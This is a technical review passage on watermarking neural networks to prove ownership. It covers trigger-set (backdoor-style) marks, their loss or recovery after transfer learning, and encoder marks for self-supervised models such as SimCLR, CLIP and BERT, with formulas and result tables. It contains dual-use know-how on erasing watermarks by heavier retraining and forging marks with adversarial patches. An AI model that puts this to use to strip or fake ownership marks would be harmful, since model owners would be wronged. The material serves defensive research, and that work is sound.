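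The proof assumes that the trigger set is persistent, and one could try to extend this assumption to new tasks. Adi and colleagues call a trigger set persistent if removing it while keeping the model accurate takes as long as reaching the same accuracy from an arbitrary starting model. In transfer, this would mean that a thief could not remove the mark and keep the benefit of the stolen encoder. Chen and colleagues' experiments contradict this for STL-10, where they removed the mark and kept an accuracy that training from scratch on 5,000 labelled images would not have reached. Adi and colleagues leave open how much a party may change a model before the original owner loses the claim to it.

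The formal scheme also makes no provision for a re-attached head. Its verification takes a complete model, whereas the repaired test combines the suspect's encoder with a head that the owner supplies. The published commitments cover the trigger images and their labels but not this head. That is a serious omission, because a dishonest owner could obtain the suspect encoder and then construct a head that passes the test. A head for 512 features has 512 adjustable weights per class. If the features of the 100 trigger pictures are linearly independent, which is likely for 100 different pictures, some setting of these weights gives every picture its chosen label, whichever encoder produced the features. An owner who wants to rely on a saved head should therefore commit to it along with the trigger set, before the dispute begins.

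### Teaching the model its old classes again

In *Persistent and Unforgeable Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Willson and colleagues (2019) restore the missing classes without using the old head. Their mark is a 6 × 6 pixel block that the owner lays over an ordinary image at a secret position. The block replaces the normal pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, with +2,000 where its pattern p is white and −2,000 where it is black. The owner's digital signature determines the pattern, the position and one class y_W.

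The owner trains the network from the start to respond to the block in two ways. If F is the network, x an image with the right label y, and x ⊕ p the same image with the block on it, then

null part: F(x ⊕ p) = F(x) = y,

true part: F(x ⊕ inv(p)) = y_W,

where inv(p) is the pattern with black and white exchanged. The null part teaches the network to ignore the pattern, and the true part teaches it to give the class y_W to any image that carries the inverse. The true part is an ordinary trigger with unusual pixel values. Li and colleagues added the null part mainly to stop a thief from putting a second mark into the finished network, since training it to ignore another pattern wrecks its normal accuracy. In verification the score is the lower of the two success rates, and the decision threshold is 80 percent.

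A change of task was tested by moving a watermarked recogniser for the 43 German traffic signs in GTSRB to 17 kinds of American sign, using 3,987 training images. The new model kept the original's first seven layers, added a dense layer and a new head, and was trained for 200 epochs. Because the class y_W is a German sign, the American recogniser cannot output it.

The recovery begins by replacing the last layer with a new, random one that has 43 outputs. The owner then trains the network briefly on ordinary German signs, none of which carries the block. This training covers the same layers that the thief retrained, and the owner can identify them by comparing the derived model's weights with those of the base model. Afterwards the owner tests both parts of the mark. The 2019 version gives these results after recovery:

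| Layers retrained for American signs | Accuracy on German signs | True part | Null part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added layers only | 93.3% | 100% | 98.9% |
| All dense layers | 93.7% | 100% | 99.2% |
| All layers | 93.6% | 100% | 95.0% |

The true part came back within five epochs. In a revised version from 2020, Li and colleagues used three epochs and four transfer settings, and the recovered mark scored between 92.9 and 95.7 percent, far above the threshold. These scores are probably lower partly because an answer counts toward the revised null part only if it is both correct and unchanged, so ordinary mistakes reduce the score.

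The recovery avoids the main weakness of the re-attached head, because the new head starts from random numbers and learns only from clean images, so it cannot carry the mark itself. Any link between the block and y_W must come from the layers that the thief took. The images do have to be clean, because an owner could otherwise train the mark into a model that was not stolen during recovery. Li and colleagues suggest that a third party could audit the procedure, which would mean handing over the training images as well as the suspect model.

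The perfect scores on the true part are weaker evidence of ownership than they look. Li and colleagues observe that any block of such extreme values makes a network assign all images to the same class, whether or not anyone trained it on that block. An unmarked network will therefore tend to score either 100 percent or nothing on the true part, and with 43 classes it should hit the right one about once in 43 attempts, which is far too often for proof of ownership. Most of the evidence has to come from the null part. An unmarked network gives the unchanged answer for only about 3 percent of German signs with the block on them, because the extreme pixels drown out the rest of the image.

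### The control that is missing

Li and colleagues report the recovery only for derived models whose base model carried the mark. They also trained derived models from an unmarked base model, to show that the mark does not hurt transfer. With all layers retrained, the models from the unmarked base reached 92.1 percent accuracy on American signs, compared with 91.2 percent for those from the marked base. The models from the unmarked base could have served as a control, but neither version of the paper reports the result of applying the recovery to them.

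Running the recovery on unmarked models would separate two explanations for a high score. The stolen layers could have contained the mark all along, with the new head making it visible, or a few epochs of training on German signs could teach even an unmarked network of this design to ignore a block of extreme pixels. If unmarked models stayed near 3 percent on the null part after recovery, the second explanation would be ruled out. If some of them rose towards 80 percent, the owner would need a higher threshold or a different test.

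Unmarked models' scores would very probably stay low after a transfer and recovery. Clean images contain no extreme pixels, so the recovery should not train a network to ignore them. The response also depends on the particular pattern. On the marked German recogniser, before any transfer, a pattern that nobody had trained into it scored zero on the true part and 5.7 percent on the null part. In the revised version, Li and colleagues tested 1,000 random marks on ten unmarked models, none of which had gone through a transfer or a recovery. Running the same trial on recovered models would take little work and would supply the missing evidence.

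More recent work extends the idea of recovery but does not include this control. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) presents retraining on clean data as a new way to restore a weakened trigger set, though Li and colleagues had already used a similar procedure. Ngo, Heng and colleagues put five kinds of trigger-based mark into CIFAR-10 classifiers, fine-tuned these for 50 epochs on other images of the same ten classes, and then retrained them for 30 epochs on the owner's original images. In many cases the classifiers went back to giving the chosen answers to the trigger images, although the retraining included none of those images.

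Recovery worked best for trigger images unlike anything in the training data, such as the photographs of house numbers used here. In ResNet-18, the watermark carried by these images recovered after fine-tuning at all three learning rates tested, although at the two higher rates the scores swung widely from epoch to epoch. Watermarks that used images with text laid over them recovered poorly, and retraining sometimes weakened them further. Ngo and colleagues explain the successes by the shape of the training loss. If fine-tuning has not pushed the weights out of the valley where the owner's training left them, retraining on the owner's data can move them back towards the bottom, where the model also gives the trigger images their assigned labels.

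These experiments leave the classes unchanged. Ngo and colleagues mention that a new domain often requires new last layers, but they don't examine that case. They also state that retraining restores the mark only in a model that once carried it, but they report no results for an unmarked model put through the same steps.

A partial control used separate copies trained on the original CIFAR-10 images with the marked model's answers as labels, so they shared none of its weights. Retraining these copies on clean data did not raise their trigger scores, which is evidence that clean data alone does not create the mark in a model that shares no weights with the marked one.

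The same copies also show why fully unmarked models are necessary. In this experiment, every trigger image had the same chosen answer, "airplane". Before any retraining, one copy, a small vision transformer, already gave that answer for 96.5 percent of the house numbers, and another did so for 87.5 percent. The copies may have picked up the mark from the marked model's answers. But they had seen only its answers to ordinary photographs, and a network might label house numbers as airplanes without any exposure to the mark. With a single chosen answer, that one tendency is enough to produce what looks like the whole mark. Only unmarked models with the same design and training could distinguish the two explanations.

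Random labels could avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose an owner gives 100 pictures random labels, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, but tests them with the procedure of Li and colleagues, training a fresh head on clean data. No part of an innocent company's network would have been trained on the random labels, so the guessing calculation would be valid again. With ten classes, 65 matches out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence even without controls. Neither group tried this combination, so it is unknown whether a fresh head would produce that many matches after a real change of task.

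A method that uses no watermark shows what a test with built-in controls looks like. *Copy, Right?* (2021) presents DeepJudge, a set of measures that compare how two networks respond to the same inputs. One of them is the average distance between their outputs at a given hidden layer l,

LOD = (1/|T|) Σₓ ‖f^l(x) − f̂^l(x)‖,

where f belongs to the owner's network, f̂ to the suspect, and T is here a set of test inputs that the owner generates from the original network. The thresholds come from networks that have the owner's architecture but an independent training run, either on the same data from a different random start or on different data. On CIFAR-10, stolen networks with a new head and all layers retrained on the original task had a distance of about 0.8, while independent ones had about 12. A comparison of hidden layers needs no class labels, and it still separated stolen from independent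 networks without error after a thief had moved a CIFAR-10 network to another dataset with a new last layer.

This is better evidence that one model was derived from another than either repaired trigger test provides. However, a small distance shows only that two networks are related, not which came first. It also doesn't place the owner's identity in the model as a trigger set can, and *Copy, Right?* acknowledges that only a watermark can do this.

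### The price is access to the model

Both repairs give up the black-box check, the main attraction of a trigger set. To re-attach a head, the owner needs at least the features the suspect encoder produces. The recovery procedure requires more, because someone has to replace a layer and train the network.

An owner with that much access could also read a weight mark, if the model has one. In tests by Fan and colleagues, weight marks survived transfer far better than trigger sets. A trigger set is therefore a poor substitute for a weight mark when the owner expects thieves to change the task, though it may be useful as additional evidence.

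The re-attached head also shares a weakness with weight marks. If a thief shuffles the 512 features and rearranges the new head to match, the owner's saved head multiplies each feature by a weight meant for another and no longer gives the chosen answers. The owner would first have to work out the new order, for example by running the same images through the original and stolen encoders and pairing the features that respond alike. The recovery procedure of Li and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because a freshly trained head adapts to any order.

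Ngo and colleagues suggest a way to retrain a suspect model without seeing its weights. Some cloud services let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, so an owner could upload the original training images, retrain the model and then send it the trigger set. If the model had been moved to a new task, the service would also have to let the owner replace the head with one for the original classes. A thief has no reason to offer this, and the owner would have to give the training data to the company it suspects.

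The null part of the mark by Li and colleagues requires only that the answer stay the same when the block appears, so it doesn't depend on what the classes are. They found that it survived the move to American signs without any recovery. In principle, an owner could test it by sending the service each image with and without the block. But an ordinary image file can't store a pixel 2,000 times brighter than white, so a service that accepts only photographs would never pass the block on to the network. The null part is also weaker evidence without the true part. Li and colleagues found that it produced some false positives on its own, possibly because some regions of an image hardly affect the answer in any network.

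## Why does a trigger set persist in some transfers and vanish in others?

An owner can check a trigger set after a change of task only if the retrained encoder still processes the trigger pictures roughly as it did before. The thief's training data are traffic signs and include no trigger pictures, so the training neither preserves the answers the owner chose for those pictures nor works directly against them. The answers change because retraining on traffic signs alters the weights that also process the trigger pictures.

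### Forgetting as a side effect

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often gets worse at the first, because the later training changes weights that the earlier task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues regard the trigger set as one such earlier task.

A short calculation shows what determines the speed of forgetting. Let θ be the encoder's weights, and let m(θ) be the margin of one trigger picture under the owner's saved head, meaning the amount by which the score of the chosen class exceeds that of its nearest rival. If L is the thief's loss on the new task and η the learning rate, one training step changes the margin by about

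Δm ≈ −η ∇m(θ) · ∇L(θ).

The chosen label affects only ∇m, the gradient of the margin, which the thief never computes. If ∇m is at right angles to the gradient of the thief's loss, a training step leaves the mark unchanged. If the two point partly in the same direction, the step weakens it. Over all of training, the margin can fall by at most s · d, where d is the distance between the old and new weights and s is the steepest slope of m on the line between them. The trigger therefore keeps its chosen label as long as s · d is smaller than the original margin, as it is in frozen transfer, where d is zero.

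Gan, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, measured how far the weights of a marked classifier moved, as a fraction of the length of its weight vector. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images moved them by 0.14. The network stayed accurate on normal images but gave the chosen answer to few of its triggers. Moving the weights by only 0.03 in the direction that harms the mark fastest left it giving that answer to almost none. Fine-tuning is inefficient at erasing a mark because it isn't aimed at doing so, but it can still erase one if it moves the weights far enough.

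Gan and colleagues strengthen the mark during the original training. At each step, they find the small change to the weights that damages the mark most, then train the network to give the chosen answers even after that change. On CIFAR-10, the change is 2 percent of the weights' length. They tested the mark against removal attempts that used other images of the same classes, so their experiments don't cover a new set of labels.

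The number of layers updated during training matters because each additional layer allows more weights to change. When *DeepTracer* tested its own watermark with further training on the original tasks, updating only the last layer damaged the watermark less than updating all of them. The lowest score, 56.7 percent, came from a CIFAR-100 classifier with a new head and every layer updated.

The learning rate also affects how far retraining moves the model's weights, but its effect depends on the training algorithm. Adi and colleagues retrained at 0.001 with stochastic gradient descent, in which a small gradient produces a small step. Ngo and colleagues used 0.001 with Adam, which rescales the steps so that their size depends much less on the size of the gradient. That rate was gentle in the first study but the harshest of three in the second. Gan and colleagues add that many watermarks came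 to be seen as resistant to fine-tuning because of tests that used only small learning rates.

### The same test with opposite results

After Adi and colleagues gently retrained their models, the models still gave the chosen answers for between 24 and 72 of the 100 abstract pictures. These results are above the thresholds set by Chen and colleagues, which are 20 percent for CIFAR-10, 10 percent for CIFAR-100 and 3 percent for ImageNet32.

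Chen and colleagues ran the same re-attached-head test on ResNet-18 after heavier retraining of all layers on STL-10. Their base models had been trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with 32 × 32 pixel images. After retraining, none of the four kinds of trigger mark they tried scored above its threshold.

The next table shows how much removing the mark reduced accuracy on STL-10. "Unrestricted" is the accuracy when the thief ignores the mark, and "mark removed" is the accuracy when the trigger score must end at or below the threshold.

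| Triggers in the base model | From CIFAR-10, unrestricted | From CIFAR-10, mark removed | From ImageNet32, unrestricted | From ImageNet32, mark removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the word "TEST" on them | 82.06% | 82.96% | 92.95% | 88.89% |
| Abstract pictures with random labels | 82.89% | 82.83% | 92.39% | 90.39% |
| Ordinary photographs with wrong labels | 84.03% | 84.03% | 92.16% | 91.01% |
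| Slightly distorted photographs with true labels | 83.66% | 83.66% | 92.46% | 92.46% |

A thief who starts from a CIFAR-10 model loses almost no accuracy by removing the watermark. In three pairs of figures, the accuracy with the watermark removed matches the best accuracy from retraining to two decimal places, probably because the most accurate retraining had already pushed the watermark below its threshold. If so, a thief who tuned the training only for accuracy would have erased the watermark without knowing it existed.

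With the encoder pretrained on ImageNet32, removing the watermark lowered accuracy by two points when the triggers were abstract pictures and by four when they were photographs with text. This encoder is also more useful to the thief, bringing accuracy on STL-10 to about 92 percent instead of 83. Heavy retraining probably damages some of its general features, and 5,000 labelled photographs are too few to rebuild them. The resulting model is still far more accurate than a network trained from scratch on those photographs, which reached only 66.15 percent. With two further techniques, Chen and colleagues removed all four marks and ended slightly above the unrestricted accuracies.

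The two studies are consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues embedded the abstract pictures as Adi and colleagues had done, then continued training on the original task while raising the learning rate in stages. The trigger score barely changed at the rate Adi and colleagues had used, and fell substantially only at much higher rates. Each increase also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, but that accuracy recovered with further training while the trigger score kept falling. This happened because every batch of ordinary images helps to restore performance on the ordinary task but contains nothing that would restore the mark.

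The persistence that Adi and colleagues observed therefore depended on their training settings, and an owner cannot count on a thief to choose the same ones. Gentle retraining also did not produce a better model, since theirs reached 81.9 percent on STL-10, about a point less than the model from which Chen and colleagues had removed the abstract pictures.

Chen and colleagues report only that the trigger scores after transfer were within the thresholds, not the scores themselves. A model from CIFAR-10 could still match 20 of the 100 abstract pictures and count as clean, although uniform guessing would produce that many matches only about once in 500 attempts. With 1,000 classes, guessing would produce 3 or more matches about once in 6,600 attempts. Some trace of the mark may therefore have remained, but far too little for a convincing claim of ownership.

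The thresholds also make the marks hard to compare. The mark made of distorted photographs has a threshold of 58 percent, so its score has to fall by only 42 points for it to count as removed, while the score of the abstract pictures has to fall by 80 points on CIFAR-10 and 97 on ImageNet32. This may be why removing the distorted-photograph mark did not reduce accuracy.

### New data and late marks

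A trigger set usually survives further training on the original classes better than a change of task. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, tested several kinds of trigger mark in CIFAR-10 classifiers by fine-tuning the classifiers on either other CIFAR-10 images or ten classes chosen from CIFAR-100. Every mark, including their own, scored lower after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. For the mark of Adi and colleagues, 84 percent of the chosen answers survived fine-tuning on the old classes and 41 percent survived fine-tuning on the new ones.

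The contrast was most striking for an entangled watermark. Its owner trains the network to produce similar features for trigger pictures and ordinary images, so that the two tasks rely on the same parts of the network. In tests by Wen and colleagues, further training on CIFAR-10 raised the watermark's score from 87 to 96 percent, while training on the CIFAR-100 classes lowered it to 64 percent. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images apparently reinforced the features they shared with the mark, while images from other classes changed those features. Sharing features can therefore make a mark vulnerable when the model moves to a new task, even though it protects the mark on the original one.

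Persistence also depends on when the owner embeds the mark. Adi and colleagues found that trigger sets learned from the start of training generally withstood retraining on the original task as well as or better than those added to a finished classifier. One plausible reason is that adding a mark late changes the trained weights only slightly, so another small change can undo it.

In the transfers from ImageNet32, too, the thief loses the least accuracy when removing the two marks that the owner adds to an already trained network, the wrongly labelled photographs and the distorted ones. This is only weak evidence that marks embedded late are easier to remove, because the marks also differ in their triggers and the distorted photographs have the lenient threshold. A fair comparison would embed the same trigger set early in one model and late in another, then move both models to the same new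 task.

### Should the mark share the network's ordinary features?

Wen and colleagues attribute the loss of trigger marks to the marks' reliance on secret features unrelated to the network's main task. They build triggers from ordinary training images instead. One version places an airplane in the top left corner of a larger picture and a cat in the bottom right. Another blends two overlaid photographs. Both kinds of trigger are labeled as a third class. They also switch off a random part of the weights at each training step, so that the mark spreads through the network rather than depending on a small group of weights.

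These function-coupled marks kept 82.2 and 86.7 percent of their chosen answers after the move from CIFAR-10 to ten CIFAR-100 classes, more than any other mark in the comparison. The classes changed, but their number stayed the same in this and two further transfers, and all the retraining used small learning rates. Wen and colleagues report the derived models' accuracy on the old task but not on the new one, so readers cannot tell whether the retraining went far enough to produce a model that a thief could use.

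*DeepTracer* develops the same idea further. It groups the classes by their features, picks four that together cover most of the range, shrinks one image from each and tiles the four into a single picture. The chosen answer is the class that an unmarked model finds least likely for such pictures. The training loss is

L = L_pri + L_wm + 0.01 L_intra + 3 L_inter,

where L_pri is the loss on the main task and L_wm the loss on the triggers. L_intra draws the outputs for each class, including the triggers assigned to it, towards a common centre, and L_inter keeps them away from the centres of other classes.

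This design responds to a different kind of theft, the main one *DeepTracer* considers, in which the thief never obtains the weights and instead trains a new network on the victim's answers. The paper's activation maps show that abstract pictures and ordinary photographs activate largely separate parts of a marked network. A thief's ordinary queries therefore reveal little about the mark, and the copy doesn't learn it. In one such attack on CIFAR-10, the copy gave the chosen answers to 44 percent of the abstract pictures and to 99 percent of the tiled ones.

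A thief who copies the weights already has the mark, and separation could then protect it. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero for every traffic sign, the gradient is zero for all weights into and out of it, so training on signs leaves those weights unchanged, apart from any weight decay. A mark that depended only on such units would survive full fine-tuning. Real trigger sets also depend on shared layers, which is why Chen and colleagues could remove the abstract pictures. But because separation can protect a mark in principle, the diagnosis in *DeepTracer* does not automatically apply to copied weights.

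*DeepTracer* also tested full fine-tuning and frozen transfer of copied weights, moving Fashion-MNIST classifiers to MNIST, CIFAR-10 classifiers to STL-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers to 100 classes of ImageNet. In every case, the transferred models still gave the chosen answers to at least 70 percent of the triggers, against a threshold of 20 percent. Each new task had the same number of classes as the old one. The classes themselves changed, although CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten.

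The derived models were often poor, which weakens this result. Those for STL-10 averaged 66.5 percent accuracy, about what Chen and colleagues reached without a stolen model, though with a different network. Those for ImageNet averaged 8.7 percent, which is too low to be worth stealing a model for.

The scores after frozen transfer are also hard to interpret. For the move to MNIST they were 86.8 percent with the old head and 86.2 percent with a new one, but it is unclear from the description of the test which head classified the triggers. The owner's saved head should give all the same chosen answers as before, unless normalisation layers shifted the features. There is no reason to expect a new head to assign the tiled pictures to the same output as before. The unmarked models used to check for false alarms all stayed on the original task, so unmarked models moved to the new tasks would be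 needed to show whether 20 percent is still a suitable threshold there.

In recovery tests by Ngo and colleagues, house-number triggers recovered better than photographs with text over them, which suggests that overlap with ordinary images can even harm a mark. They suspect that training on ordinary photographs interferes with triggers that share most of their content with those photographs.

Whether a trigger set persists may depend more on conflict with the new training data than on overlap. A photograph of a cat with a word over it still looks mostly like a cat, so training on ordinary cat pictures pushes the model away from the chosen answer "airplane". A tile of four different objects has no natural label, so ordinary pictures conflict less directly with its chosen answer. Testing this explanation would require comparing both kinds of trigger in models whose weights have moved the same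 distance from the original, which none of these studies did.

### A mark in a separate network

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, take separation to its limit. They leave the owner's network untouched and train a second, small network, PTYNet, to recognise secret image backgrounds. For an input x, the combined score of a class is

y(x) = y_target(x) + α · y_PTYNet(x),

where both terms are probabilities and α sets the influence of the plug-in. PTYNet has an additional output for pictures without a secret background, and the formula leaves this output out. An ordinary picture therefore gets almost the same answer as before, while a picture with a secret background gets the chosen one.

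PTYNet's mark shares no weights with the owner's encoder, so retraining the encoder cannot damage it. Wang and colleagues list fine-tuning, pruning and changes to the input as removal attempts, none of which requires new classes. But a thief who builds a traffic-sign recogniser from the encoder discards the old head, and PTYNet contributes only to that head's scores. The thief therefore leaves the whole mark behind, perhaps without noticing it. Coupling at least places the mark in the encoder, which the thief wants to keep.

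### Why a faded mark can return

Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with five kinds of trigger-based watermark, including those of Adi and colleagues and of Gan and colleagues. Trigger scores fell for all five, and none was consistently the most durable. Retraining on the owner's original images often revived the marks. They explain this by saying that fine-tuning had not pushed the weights out of a local minimum, or valley, of the training loss.

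To examine this, Ngo and colleagues plotted the path of the weights on a two-dimensional map of the trigger loss. When retraining on the original images began, the path usually turned sharply toward lower trigger loss. Copies trained only on a marked model's answers did not turn this way, and they did not recover. They had started from other weights, so they presumably lay in a different valley. The maps support the explanation but do not prove it. Two dimensions cannot faithfully represent millions of weights, and the projection was accurate only near the end of each path. Ngo and colleagues also used the learning rate as a stand-in for the distance travelled, so their results do not show how wide the valley is.

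All of these experiments kept the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A mark is less certain to return after a move to a new task, because the new loss may have its low points elsewhere and training can carry the weights out of the original valley. The pixel-block mark did return after the move from German to American traffic signs, so recovery is possible when the tasks are similar. Nobody has tested whether the five marks of Ngo and colleagues return after a move to a new task.

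Ngo and colleagues found that, in most cases, trigger pictures kept their assigned labels better after transfer when they all shared one label than when the labels varied. They suggest that using several labels takes up more of the network's capacity and leaves fewer examples of each. But a single shared label is weaker evidence of ownership than random labels, so the more convincing mark probably fades sooner.

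## Can an image encoder be marked so that any classifier built on it reveals the theft?

An owner who wants a black-box check to work after a thief moves the model to a new task has to put the mark in the encoder and make it detectable in the outputs of whatever head the thief adds.

Developers train many valuable encoders by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. In SimCLR and MoCo v2, two common methods for images, the encoder learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and different features to different photographs.

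Lv and colleagues identify two difficulties for the owner of such an encoder. The owner can change only the encoder, but sees only the answers of the classifier the thief built on it. The owner must also add the mark before knowing the classifier's task, so cannot choose a specific answer, such as "automobile" or "speed limit", for a secret input. The owner can still choose how answers relate to one another. Published designs use a secret pattern that changes the answer, keeps it the same where it would normally change, or gives every image the same answer.

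### A pattern that changes the answer

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, proposed a mark that makes classifiers get patterned images wrong. The pattern p is a block of 10 × 10 pixels in the bottom right corner. Let g₀ be the original encoder, g the marked one, and x ⊕ p the image x with the pattern on it. The owner starts from g₀ and trains g to minimise the average over many images of

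sim(g₀(x), g(x ⊕ p)) − 0.5 · sim(g₀(x), g(x)),

where sim is the cosine similarity of two feature lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term pushes the features of a patterned image away from their normal values, and the second keeps the features of clean images where they were.

To check a suspect classifier, the owner collects images that suit its task, sends each one with and without the pattern, and counts how often the label changes. Wu and colleagues froze marked encoders and added heads for STL-10, GTSRB and SVHN, a dataset of digits from house numbers. The pattern changed 80 to 94 percent of the labels with marked encoders and 4.5 to 55 percent with unmarked ones. The pattern is a block that covers a tenth of a 32 × 32 image, so it can easily mislead a weak classifier even when the encoder is unmarked. The 55 percent came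 from a digit classifier that was right only two times in three. Wu and colleagues list reducing false positives as a goal for future work.

They also report that the mark survived fine-tuning of all layers, with the pattern still changing 82 to 87 percent of answers. But the fully fine-tuned traffic-sign classifier was only 63 percent accurate, against 82 percent with a frozen encoder, so a thief would have had little use for it. In *AWEncoder*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained all layers on the new tasks and got traffic-sign classifiers that were 97 to 99 percent accurate. The pattern then changed only 48 to 55 percent of the answers.

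A forger can also imitate this mark without knowing the owner's pattern. Gradient descent can find a universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that disturbs a network's features on almost any image. Lv and colleagues computed such a patch from an encoder that carried Wu and colleagues' mark. The patch changed 92.3 percent of the answers in downstream classifiers, while the owner's pattern changed 89.0 percent on average. Computing the patch requires access to the encoder, which a thief already has.

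Ordinary encoders have this weakness too. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes patterns computed from a pre-trained encoder that fool classifiers even when the attacker doesn't know their task. The patterns still worked after full fine-tuning on classes from CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. A pattern that changes most of a classifier's answers is therefore evidence that whoever made the pattern had access to the encoder, but anyone with that access could have made one.

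### A pattern that no longer changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues turn this vulnerability into a mark. They first compute an adversarial perturbation q, a faint change that the owner can add to any image and that alters no pixel by more than 15 brightness levels. Starting from a secret key image k, in their case an airplane, they choose q to minimise the average of

1 − sim(g₀(x + q), g₀(k)).

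In the original encoder, adding q to any image moves its features close to those of the airplane. The owner then trains the encoder further so that it produces the same features with and without q. If adding q changes only a small share of a classifier's labels, this indicates that the classifier's encoder carries the mark.

Zhang and colleagues compared their mark with the earlier one, using SimCLR and MoCo v2 encoders and three new tasks. The table gives the share of labels that changed.

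| Mark | Unmarked, encoder frozen | Marked, encoder frozen | Unmarked, all layers retrained | Marked, all layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (a high share indicates the mark) | 14–32% | 82–92% | 16–30% | 42–62% |
| Zhang and colleagues (a low share indicates the mark) | 68–86% | 4–11% | 60–66% | 18–24% |

After full retraining, the closest results for the perturbation are still 36 points apart, compared with 12 points for the corner pattern. This gap is less convincing than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues computed q from the same unmarked encoder they used in the comparison, so q naturally works on it. An innocent company's encoder has different weights, and q might have little effect on it. The owner would then see few changed labels and mistake that encoder for a stolen one.

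In one test, Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation from a larger network, ResNet-50, and applied it to a marked ResNet-18, where it changed 60 to 67 percent of the answers. This is partly reassuring, because such perturbations can evidently carry over from one encoder to another. The owner's own q still needs to be tested on many independent encoders, including some trained to resist adversarial perturbations. A company may train its encoder that way for security, and its classifier would then ignore q for reasons unrelated to theft. The owner cannot simply use a stronger perturbation, because when Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 20, the marked encoders themselves changed 73 to 81 percent of their answers.

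### A pattern that makes all answers alike

SSL-WM, the method of Lv and colleagues, gives the owner a positive signal to look for. The marked encoder produces nearly the same features for every image that carries the secret pattern, whether the image shows a dog or a stop sign. The owner trains the encoder with

L = L_utility + λ L_wm,

L_wm = −Σ sim(g(xᵢ ⊕ p), g(xⱼ ⊕ p)), summed over all pairs of different images i and j.

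L_utility is the encoder's ordinary self-supervised loss, and λ sets the strength of the mark. L_wm rewards the encoder for giving any two patterned images similar features. It doesn't specify what those features should be, and it uses no labels.

This is enough to affect any later classifier. Suppose the features of every patterned image point in one direction u and differ only in length. A head with weights v_c for class c then gives an image whose features have length a the scores a(v_c · u). The class with the largest v_c · u gets the highest score for every positive a, apart from the small influence of the head's constants. Which class that is depends on the thief's training, so the owner can't predict it, but can expect most patterned images to be assigned to the same one.

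The features also have to match for kinds of image that the owner didn't use in training. Lv and colleagues therefore put the pattern on 8,000 images from several sources, including ordinary photographs and traffic signs. They reasoned that an encoder that responds to the pattern in the same way across several kinds of image will probably do so for another kind too. To test this, they left out the dataset for the encoder's new task. For example, an encoder that would later classify GTSRB signs wasn't trained on GTSRB images with the pattern.

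The check needs only the top label for each image and has four steps:

1. Collect several sets of clean images for the suspect's task, each with 30 images per class.
2. Put the pattern on the images of one further set.
3. Send all the images to the suspect and calculate the entropy of the labels in each set, a measure of how varied they are.
4. Calculate how far the entropy of the patterned set lies below that of the clean sets.

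With M classes, and yᵢ as the share of a set's images that receive label i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, for i from 1 to M.

(Lv and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, which would make every entropy negative or zero.) The outlier index compares the entropy of the patterned set, H_p, with the median of all the sets:

index = (median(H) − H_p) / (1.4826 · MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the entropies from their own median. If the entropies follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. An index above 3 counts as proof of the mark.

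For a recogniser of 43 traffic signs, each set holds 1,290 images. If the answers to clean images fall evenly on all signs, the entropy is log₂ 43, or about 5.43 bits. Now suppose that 95 percent of the patterned images get the same answer and the rest fall evenly on the other 42 signs. Their entropy is

0.95 · log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 · log₂(42/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.49 = 0.56 bits.

If 1.4826 · MAD is 0.1 bits, the index is about 49. With ten clean sets, the owner would have to send about 14,000 images. Lv and colleagues recommend mixing a few patterned images among many clean ones, so that a thief who monitors the encoder's features doesn't notice a run of identical features.

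### How the mark fared on new tasks

Lv and colleagues marked six encoders. They trained four on CIFAR-10: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL (another method that compares altered copies) and BiGAN, which learns by generating images. The other two, CLIP (OpenAI's encoder for images and captions) and BERT (a text encoder), were released models that they trained further to add the mark. They kept the image encoders frozen while training the new heads, but fine-tuned all of BERT.

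In 22 combinations of encoder and task, the average index for marked models was 33.5 and the lowest was 3.67. No unmarked model scored above 1.22. The mark lowered accuracy by 0.41 points on average, though a BiGAN encoder lost almost six points on traffic signs.

They then fine-tuned all layers of two image encoders:

| Encoder and new task | Accuracy, frozen | Index, frozen | Accuracy, all layers trained | Index, all layers trained |
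|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 99.5 | 85.2% | 34.1 |
| SimCLR, CINIC-10 | 70.3% | 37.5 | 75.1% | 45.9 |
| SimCLR, STL-10 | 71.3% | 22.2 | 76.0% | 44.8 |
| SimCLR, GTSRB | 64.3% | 53.4 | 98.0% | 480.5 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 4.2 | 86.0% | 31.9 |
| CLIP, STL-10 | 92.6% | 57.1 | 81.8% | 21.5 |
| CLIP, GTSRB | 26.5% | 5.9 | 93.1% | 100.7 |

The two GTSRB results after full fine-tuning matter most, because the images and classes are both new and the derived models are good enough to sell. The owner can detect the mark in both models without access to their weights. Trigger sets did much worse in comparable transfers.

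The index rose in five of the seven cases, probably because its denominator shrank, since fine-tuning can hardly strengthen a mark that it ignores. A classifier that is 98 percent accurate gives almost exactly 30 answers per class for every clean set, so the entropies barely differ and the MAD is tiny. With 43 classes, the entropy cannot fall by more than 5.43 bits, so an index of 480.5 implies that 1.4826 · MAD was at most 0.011 bits. The frozen model's index of 53.4 is compatible with a spread up to nine times as wide, so the two indices could come from equally strong marks. The share of patterned images in the largest class is a better measure of how well the mark survived.

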